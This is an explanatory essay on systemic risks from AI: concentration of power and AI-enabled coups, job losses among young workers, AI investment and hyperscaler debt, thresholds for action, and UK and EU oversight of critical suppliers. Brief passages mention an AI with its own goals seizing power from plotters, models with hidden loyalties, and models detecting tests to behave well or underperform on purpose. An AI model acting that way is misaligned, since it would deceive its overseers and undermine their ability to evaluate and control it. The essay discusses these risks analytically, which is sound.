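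Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research finding that governments funded by natural resources instead of broad taxes tend to be less accountable. But Norway remained a strong democracy after it became rich from oil, probably because its institutions were well established by then. Depending less on citizens makes a government easier to corrupt, but does not guarantee that it will become corrupt.

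In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers a more extreme version, in which AI matches people across most mental work. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. He argues that advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent revolution by workers they needed. With human-level AI and capable robots, a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population size. The machines' owners could then profit from dismantling public education and would have no reason to support a guaranteed income for people who lost their jobs. Democratic institutions would break because the groups they connect would no longer need each other.

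Carvalho describes two other processes that could make this worse. A few AI companies might absorb much of the economy and become powerful enough to paralyse a country by cutting off its access to AI. People might also stop learning difficult skills because they could not compete with AI, making them even easier to replace.

Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical remedy. It could limit the power of a few AI companies, but by his own account, democratic institutions could break down even if those companies faced competition. Workers would have no more bargaining power with a thousand competing firms that didn't need them than with three. His argument therefore depends more on political safeguards, such as giving citizens a secure share of the wealth before they lose their leverage. He also assumes that the rich would mostly act together, but rival elites have often extended rights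 to win popular support against one another.

### How realistic are these scenarios?

Many people expect institutions to adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Taiwan is a recent example. In 2024, after deepfake advertisements imitating public figures spread on social media, the government convened 447 randomly chosen citizens in online groups to discuss what to do. Parliament then passed a law making platforms liable for such advertisements. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

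They reply that AI may shorten the time available from decades to years and weaken the bodies that would have to respond. The Australian and Dutch cases support both sides. Courts, journalists and inquiries eventually forced a correction, but only after the same institutions had missed or tolerated the problem for years. Adaptation is a much better answer to overload than to a coup, because a consultation can be redesigned after it fails, while a coup could remove the people who would redesign it.

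A coup carried out with robots also requires someone to build them, supply fuel and repair equipment, and a country cannot replace its army quickly. Automating the whole army would therefore be slow and visible, which gives opponents time to act. But past coups have often succeeded with a small force because the rest of the military stayed in barracks, so a plotter might need to automate only a few units and disrupt the communications of the others.

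The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would make it easier for an AI with its own goals to take power from them, because they could not easily use other people to control it. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but it would make a reckless plotter's attempt more dangerous.

The most serious objection is that nobody can test these scenarios as a whole. No AI-enabled coup is known to have happened, and a gradual loss of influence might look like ordinary politics for decades. Researchers can still test parts of the argument by training a model with a hidden loyalty to see whether auditors find it, or by checking whether military systems refuse an unlawful order. Governments can track how many people would have to cooperate for a leader to shut a parliament or freeze an opponent's bank account.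 If that number fell from thousands to a handful, the danger would have grown even if the AI models had not improved.

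## Can job losses or an investment collapse destabilise an economy?

AI could damage an economy even if nobody misused it and no model failed, a kind of danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural. If AI did many jobs well, firms might lay people off faster than those people could find other work. If it earned less than investors expect, companies that had borrowed to build data centres might be unable to repay their loans.

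People who call these dangers systemic usually point to their scale. The taxonomy by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues puts job losses and financial instability in the same category. A speaker in a committee of France's Assemblée nationale called a possible AI shock to the labour market a major political risk. The objection is that this stretches the term to cover any large and painful change. Economies lose jobs and companies all the time, and share prices often fall because investors are correcting a mistake.

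Asking whether a system has stopped functioning settles most of this disagreement. Word processors were bad for typists, but other people went on finding work as usual. Job losses would become systemic if so many people were looking for work at once that the labour market could not place them, or if their unpaid debts made banks cut lending to everyone else. Similarly, an investment collapse would be systemic only if it interrupted lending or other financial services as well as making shareholders poorer.

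### Whole jobs, and how fast they go

Suppose ten accountants each spend half their time on tasks that AI can do. Their firm could do the same work with five people. But if its prices fall and customers order twice as much, it still needs all ten. If AI could do the whole job, the firm would need none of them, however much customers ordered.

The Bank of Canada thinks AI is unlikely to eliminate most jobs and more likely to automate some of their tasks. It estimates that AI could substantially change close to a third of Canadian jobs, with receptionists and accounting clerks among the most exposed. It ranks judges among the least exposed because leaving rulings entirely to AI would be considered unethical, even though AI could technically do much of their work.

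Mass unemployment would require AI that can do whole occupations for less than people cost, in so many fields that displaced workers have few other fields to move to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds for AI replacing people in AI research, but not in other occupations.

Even then, the speed of the change would matter more than the final number of jobs lost. Imagine a country with 30 million workers where AI eventually eliminates 3 million jobs and enough new jobs appear elsewhere. If f is the share of displaced job seekers who find work each month, the number still looking after n months is

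(jobs lost per month ÷ f) × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ).

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Job seekers who find work each month | Still looking at the end | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | 125,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 10% | 1.15 million | 3.8% |
| 2 years | 5% | 1.77 million | 5.9% |

Every row assumes that 3 million jobs disappear. The last row also allows for the likelihood that people find work more slowly when many others are applying for the same jobs. For comparison, the American unemployment rate rose by about 5 percentage points between the end of 2007 and October 2009.

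The formula leaves out the knock-on effects of job losses. People who lose their jobs spend less, so shops and restaurants lay off staff whom AI could not have replaced. Some households stop paying their mortgages, and the government collects less tax just as more people claim benefits.

Firms can cut jobs gradually by not replacing people who leave. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and it hires nobody, its workforce halves in about six and a half years. That gives existing workers time to adjust, but it shuts out young people looking for their first job, so the early effects are most likely to appear among them.

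### What has happened to young workers?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and the paper ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do.

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined how many young people in France started and left permanent jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* explains that the study combined official employment records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI. Statistics Canada covered a longer period, using labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

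| Country and ages | Measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, 21–29 | New permanent contracts, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

In the United States, employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with young people's employment in other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace their work rather than to assist with it. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

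The fall in hiring in France overstates job losses, because young people in exposed occupations also left permanent jobs 23 per cent less often. An employer that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77. Its young workforce would shrink by 5 a year, rather than the 28 implied by the fall in hiring alone. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

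A study of hiring in Canada found that youth hiring fell more steeply in jobs less exposed to AI. The hiring rate in coding jobs dropped from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and firms may have overhired during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists, also pointed to American tariffs and changes in immigration. He has no doubt that AI is reshaping work but thinks it may not be eliminating entire jobs yet.

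The Bank of Canada found more cause for concern among unemployed people of all ages. It compared an occupation fully exposed to AI with one not exposed at all, and estimated that the chance of finding a job was 2.2 percentage points lower in the exposed occupation in 2015–19 and 13.9 points lower in 2025. The chance of losing a job was almost the same in both occupations. These figures are upper limits, because no real occupation is at either extreme.

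None of these studies shows that AI caused the changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The American gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that it was a mistake to attribute an earlier version of the results to AI.

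Remote work is a possible alternative explanation, because many of the jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and concluded that it was premature to blame AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in their August update that the gap remains after they account for remote work.

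Researchers in Norway used records of all the country's employers and employees and have so far found no displacement of young job seekers by AI (AlphaGalileo, *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, 2026). Norway had Europe's highest use of generative AI in 2025, so an effect should have been easier to find there. But the data end in March 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

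Even if AI caused all of the French decline, the effect would be far from a national crisis. The decline is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year, in a country with roughly 30 million people in work. The evidence is a much weaker guide to what would happen if AI began to replace whole occupations, because firms might then lay people off instead of waiting for them to leave.

### How a new model can reprice an industry

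Share prices can react to AI long before employment does. Software shares fell in early 2026, and the Bank of England cites this as an example of how new models or other AI developments can lead investors to reconsider whether an industry's business will last. Software customers might use AI to write their own programs, or need fewer subscriptions because they employ fewer people.

A company's value can drop sharply even if it has not lost a single customer. One simple formula for that value is

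next year's payout to shareholders ÷ (required return − expected growth).

Suppose a software company will pay out $100 million next year and investors require a return of 9 per cent. If they expect payouts to grow by 5 per cent a year, the company is worth $100 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $2.5 billion. If a new AI model leads them to expect growth of only 3 per cent, the company is worth $100 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) ≈ $1.7 billion, a third less. Investors can revalue every similar company in the same way on the same day.

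Unusually, companies can share this exposure without using the new model or having a supplier in common. Their lenders can be affected too, because a company that has lost a third of its value offers less security for a loan and may struggle to refinance one that falls due. The software episode fell well short of causing such problems across the financial system, and British banks showed no sign of restricting credit.

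### Who pays if the data centres disappoint?

The companies building AI are vulnerable to disappointing news about the technology. Investors' hopes for AI have pushed up these companies' share prices, and the companies are borrowing heavily to meet those hopes. By July 2026, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 accounts for around half the value of the world's shares, so the AI companies in that index made up roughly a quarter of global share value.

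Much of the borrowing is by the "hyperscalers", which the Bank of England defines as Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2025, analysts expected these five companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July, the forecast had risen to more than $1 trillion.

The Bank of England updated its assessment in November. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the main figures, and *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, covers the Bank's view of share prices.

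| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | By one measure, close to levels last seen in the dot-com bubble | Still high on some measures, despite large falls |
| Hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares | Balances at a record, up about 40% in a year | Some funds cut their borrowing, which amplified price falls |
| Hyperscalers' bonds | More issued in half a year than in all of 2025 | Expected to exceed $305 billion for the year, about 8% of bonds from highly rated companies |

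The Bank also estimated in November that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, promised purchases and guarantees. The total is what the companies might have to pay. It isn't a forecast of losses, because much of the money would buy them something useful.

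Lenders could lose money on a data centre that earns less rent than expected. For example, a developer borrows $8 billion at 7 per cent and agrees to repay it over 15 years, which costs about $880 million a year. A technology company rents the building for five years and then leaves, because newer chips need more power and cooling than the building can supply. The developer can find another tenant only at $700 million a year, and it still owes about $6.2 billion. If it defaults and the building sells for $4 billion, the lenders lose $2.2 billion.

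If a hyperscaler has guaranteed the debt, it bears the loss instead. Otherwise the loss may fall on an investment fund, or on a bank that lent to the fund. The Bank warns that developers often borrow through separate companies, so lenders may not know how much they depend on AI.

AI companies also depend on one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for any AI. If investors lose confidence in the developer, the chip maker loses both a customer and the value of its investment.

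Governments are exposed as well, because investors expect AI to raise economic growth and make public debts easier to bear. If a government's debt equals a year of national output, each percentage point of lost growth adds roughly one percentage point a year to its debt-to-output ratio. If AI disappoints investors, governments' borrowing costs could therefore rise just as they need money to support the economy.

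### Too capable or not capable enough

Highly capable AI threatens workers and established companies whose products it can replace, while disappointing AI threatens the people who financed it. A bank that lends to both software companies and data centres might seem protected, since developments that hurt one should help the other.

That protection could fail if AI became both capable and cheap. Competition might then push AI companies' prices too low for them to repay their debts, even as their models took business from software companies and put those companies' staff out of work. The protection could also fail if firms took ten years to adopt AI but the loans fell due in five. Lenders could then lose money even if the technology eventually did everything its developers had promised.

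A capability threshold might give some warning of mass job losses, but it would not help with a debt crisis caused by models that fell short of expectations.

### Would the economy absorb the shock?

Bank of England staff have modelled a severe fall in AI share prices. In their scenario, American shares lose 45 per cent over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2 per cent, with more of the damage coming from higher borrowing costs than from lower share prices. The Bank judges that British banks could withstand this, because they have passed stress tests with worse economic conditions. It also judges that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly.

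A smaller fall actually happened in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week before prices partly recovered. The loss equalled about 13 per cent of America's annual output, but the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets. Most hyperscalers also had little debt and high credit ratings when they began borrowing.

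The scenario is less reassuring about a wider crisis, because British and American government debt markets keep working throughout it. The Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. It warned in November that hedge funds that lose money on AI shares might sell government bonds to raise cash. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that British banks may be able to lend £175 billion more under planned changes to their capital rules. The Bank argues that the changes would make it easier for banks to keep lending in a crisis, but a bank that used the extra lending capacity beforehand would have less capital to absorb losses.

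Some evidence on jobs is also encouraging. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew with some uses, such as computer security, and shrank with others, such as administration. These firms might have grown partly by taking business from competitors, and the French Treasury still considers the overall effect uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026). But gradual adoption would give workers time to move, and higher productivity could create demand for them elsewhere.

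AI can already do many tasks, but the employment studies do not show it eliminating whole occupations. Some young people have probably lost opportunities because of it. Share prices have swung sharply, but AI's effects on jobs and investment have not yet caused systemic harm. It is easier to see how debt could cause such harm than how job losses could, because losses on loans have caused banking crises before, whereas no modern economy has had to replace a large share of its office jobs within a few years.

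Job losses and an investment collapse also call for different defences. Central banks can lend to sound banks that run short of cash, and regulators can require lenders to measure their exposure to AI. Neither would help someone whose occupation had disappeared. Unemployment benefits would keep that person spending and paying the mortgage for a while, which would slow the spread of the damage, but most benefits are designed for people who will soon find similar work. Governments could get an early warning by tracking how long displaced workers take to find a job, because the average time would start to rise before total employment fell very far.

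## Should the threshold be set on the model or on the system that depends on it?

Unemployment benefits and central bank loans can limit the damage from AI whatever the models can do, but they help only once the damage has begun. To act earlier, someone has to set a threshold for action in advance. It could apply to a model's abilities (a capability threshold), to the probability and size of the harm (a risk threshold), or to how heavily institutions rely on one model or supplier (a dependence threshold). Setting these thresholds requires different information, and no single organisation has all of it. Developers know most about their models, intelligence agencies about likely attackers, and banks about their own backups.

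### Limits on what a model can do

A developer can check on its own, before release, whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If a test shows that the model can break into well-protected software, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release, even if it doesn't know which banks use that software. A dependence threshold would give no warning at that point, because nobody relies on an unreleased model.

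The drawback of a capability threshold is that the same capability can lead to very different amounts of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. A threshold that ignores these factors can be too strict or too lax. Delaying a model does little for banks if they have all already repaired the flaws it can exploit. A capability threshold also does not cover a mediocre model that twelve lenders rely on.

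### Limits on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose setting limits on the harm itself. For example, a risk threshold might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of criminals causing $10 billion of damage by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Regulators of dangerous industries already use such limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries also have a middle range, in which a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

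Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern what society cares about. They also let a company compare dangers in the same units. Otherwise, it might unknowingly set thresholds for hacking and for weapons that allow very different amounts of harm. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable.

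The trouble is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Suppose a developer wants to know the chance that its model will help someone shut down a country's payment system this year. It guesses that there is a 10 per cent chance that a skilled attacker will try, a 10 per cent chance that the attacker will get in, and a 10 per cent chance that the backups will then fail:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent.

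If each guess could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent, the answer could range from 0.003 to 2.7 per cent, a thousandfold difference. A laboratory test would help estimate only the attacker's chance of getting in. A company that wanted to release its model could also choose the lower guesses and present the result as scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors, including outsiders, about each step, so that no one person can skew the result.

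They advise companies to set risk thresholds first, work out which capabilities would breach them, and then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. Risk estimates should inform decisions to release a model but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. Ideally, regulators would choose the acceptable level of risk, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

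They also want companies to measure the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Measuring it this way would avoid an odd result of the EU's definition of systemic risk, under which a tenfold rise in a tiny risk can count for more than a modest rise in a large one.

The proposal fits deliberate attacks better than other routes to systemic harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only a model's direct effects, which would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. They also think the case for risk thresholds is strongest where a single event causes large-scale harm and no other company that built on the model could be held responsible. These are sensible limits on a developer's responsibility, but when many banks fail together, there will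 often be several companies between the developer and the banks.

### Two risks with the same expected cost

A regulator who wanted a simple risk threshold might limit the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Compare a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing $500 billion with a 50 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 billion:

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

0.5 × $1 billion = $500 million

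A limit of $600 million a year would allow both risks, and a limit of $400 million would forbid both, even though only the first could be systemic. The first risk is a $500 billion loss, which would exceed the combined profits of all American banks in 2025. If it fell on the banks, many might stop lending. The second is a $1 billion loss every other year, which firms and insurers can plan for.

Past losses would not reveal the difference either. Over ten years, the smaller risk would produce about five losses, while the larger one would have a 99 per cent chance of producing none, so a regulator who judged by past losses would worry about the smaller risk.

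The usual solution is to set a separate limit for each size of harm. The Dutch nuclear industry allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. An accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. Suppose a regulator applied the same rule to money and considered a 50 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss just acceptable. A loss 500 times as large would have to be 500² = 250,000 times less likely, or 0.0002 per cent a year. The $500 billion risk, at 0.1 per cent a year, would be 500 times over that limit.

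How steeply to tighten the limit depends on values, and regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

Even with a steeper rule, money is a poor measure of systemic harm. The huge fall in technology shares in November 2026 did little damage to other markets, whereas a failure that cost far less could stop people from being paid. A better risk threshold would describe the failure itself, for example by requiring less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that AI stops most of a country's payments for a day. Estimating that chance requires knowing which suppliers the banks share and what happens when one fails.

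### Which suppliers are critical?

Financial regulators in Britain and the EU have started to collect that information. Both have rules for critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. They choose these suppliers by how much finance depends on them rather than by how advanced their technology is.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to the financial sector are critical, usually on a recommendation from the regulators. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that it can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption could threaten "the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how important the supplier's services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. A company that sold meeting-room software to 500 banks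 would have many customers, but its service would not be important to essential activities. One that ran payment software for three banks might qualify if those banks handled half the country's payments. This is a better test than the EU AI Act's count of business users.

The Treasury's first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury added the data company Bloomberg, the financial technology firms Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, and BlackRock, whose software many investors use.

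The EU identifies critical technology suppliers by starting with the financial firms that use them. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), these firms keep registers of their technology contracts. The three EU financial regulators began by collecting the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A supplier they judged critical could respond in writing before the final decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). In November 2025 the regulators designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list also includes Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’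 tech providers to financial sector*.

Neither list includes a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google builds frontier models, and banks can use other companies' models through the big cloud services, so the regulators may already oversee some of the ways AI enters finance. But British oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole system, and these may not include a cloud company's AI models. Under the British test, the Treasury could designate an AI developer if enough firms came to rely on it for essential work.

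### What a designated company has to do

In Britain, a designated company must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. Tech Monitor reports that it must also test its resilience, and Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) says it must send regulators a yearly self-assessment with evidence that it is complying. Regulators do not license the company or supervise its whole business. EU regulators examine how a designated company manages risk, reports incidents, uses subcontractors and protects its systems. In both places, banks must still manage their own suppliers.

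Incident figures support this attention to suppliers. According to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026), third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA. In November the European Central Bank said that about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks began with an outside supplier, and that malicious actions made up a fairly small share of major incidents (EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026)). A limit on a model's hacking ability would not have prevented the incidents that weren't malicious.

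It is too early to tell how well the rules work. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the EU's oversight staff at about 30, or fewer than two people for each designated company. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud providers. British regulators are still asking who should pay for the oversight and will accept replies until 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

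Designation may make a supplier fail less often, but the institutions that rely on it would all still be exposed to its failures unless they had backups or a wider choice of suppliers. The rules also cover only finance, so a court system or welfare agency could come to depend on a single AI model without any regulator having to consider whether that was dangerous.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for putting much more effort into the system. They expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available. If so, withholding a dangerous model from the public only delays attackers from getting a similar one. They want many kinds of defence besides making models behave as intended, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

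They also think that people and organisations change more slowly than AI, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If so, institutions would have time to prepare before they depended heavily on it.

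Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written. The same gap may affect capability thresholds for hacking, because a tester can easily check whether a model has broken into a practice network but not whether it could stay hidden inside a real bank.

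The best argument for resilience is that it works even if nobody predicted the cause. A bank that can run its payments without its main supplier is protected whether an AI-enabled attack, a bad software update or a fire takes that supplier offline. A developer's safeguards protect only against misuse of that developer's model.

Banks, hospitals and governments pay for resilience, though, rather than the developers whose models make it necessary. Resilience is also of little use against harms that destroy the means of recovery. For example, a successful coup may leave a country unable to restore its democracy, even if it has good enough backups to restore its payment system.

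### When AI moves faster than institutions

Slow adoption protects people mainly from dangers that arise only after institutions adopt AI. A shared model cannot cause twelve banks to fail together until all twelve use it. But attackers can use AI against a bank before the bank adopts it, and the slower the bank is to change, the more time they have to attack.

Bailey told Parliament in July 2026 that frontier models had advanced faster than many experts expected and had overcome obstacles that once seemed important. He warned that they might shorten the time available to identify, contain and recover from an attack. Regulation moves at a different speed. The Bank of England began monitoring the risk from shared suppliers in 2017, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations came three years later. The Treasury expects each new designation to take about six months. If the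 length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, then over those six months it grows by a factor of

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need serious reform, so the disagreement is mostly about whether reform can come soon enough. It seems unwise to count on timely reform for cyberattacks.

 

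Restricting a powerful model for six months would help most where banks had already practised fast repairs, but it would do much less to reduce common exposure.

### How would anyone know?

These limits are of little use if nobody notices when a model or an institution crosses them. Capability tests can miss a dangerous ability because testers make too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2 per cent of attempts. Testers who run it ten times have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), while an attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one. If all ten test attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

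A model might also detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the company in the test has an invented name or the network has no real users. It could then follow rules it would break in ordinary use, or perform below its ability. Repeating the test would not help, since every run would contain the same clue. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, and developers can keep monitoring a model after release, but monitoring may reveal the ability only when someone is already using it.

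Tests can also overstate how well a tool works. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in the company's internal checks. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that had used the internal results to decide how far to rely on the tool would have relied on it too much.

Incident reports show what happens in real use. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve risk estimates. Reports from many firms can also reveal a shared weakness that no single firm could see. If 40 banks report trouble on the same morning and all trace it to one AI supplier, regulators learn of a dependence they may not have known about. But they learn of it only after a failure, and a very reliable supplier could go years without causing an incident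 to report. The EU's contract registers can reveal such a dependence earlier, provided they include the suppliers' own suppliers.

A stress test of many firms at once can reveal weaknesses that individual tests miss. Suppose twelve banks each plan to move to the same emergency data centre if their main supplier fails, and the centre has room for four. Each bank would pass a test on its own, but if all twelve had to move on the same day, the centre would have no room for eight of them. Bailey says the Bank of England's tests will probably need to give more weight to disruption that hits several firms or spreads through shared technology suppliers. Outside finance, the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a whole country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, partly because tests of models alone are poor at predicting risk.

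The results of a stress test could also help a developer set a capability threshold. If an exercise showed that a country's payments would survive the loss of three large banks but not five, the developer could test whether its model would help one group of attackers disable five at once. Regulators would have to share some of what they had learned, which is awkward because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. Bailey has said that the Bank cannot publish some of its information about individual firms' defences. The developer would also have to revise the threshold whenever the banks changed. If all five moved to the same supplier, attackers would need only one break-in, and a model that had been below the threshold could cross it without changing.
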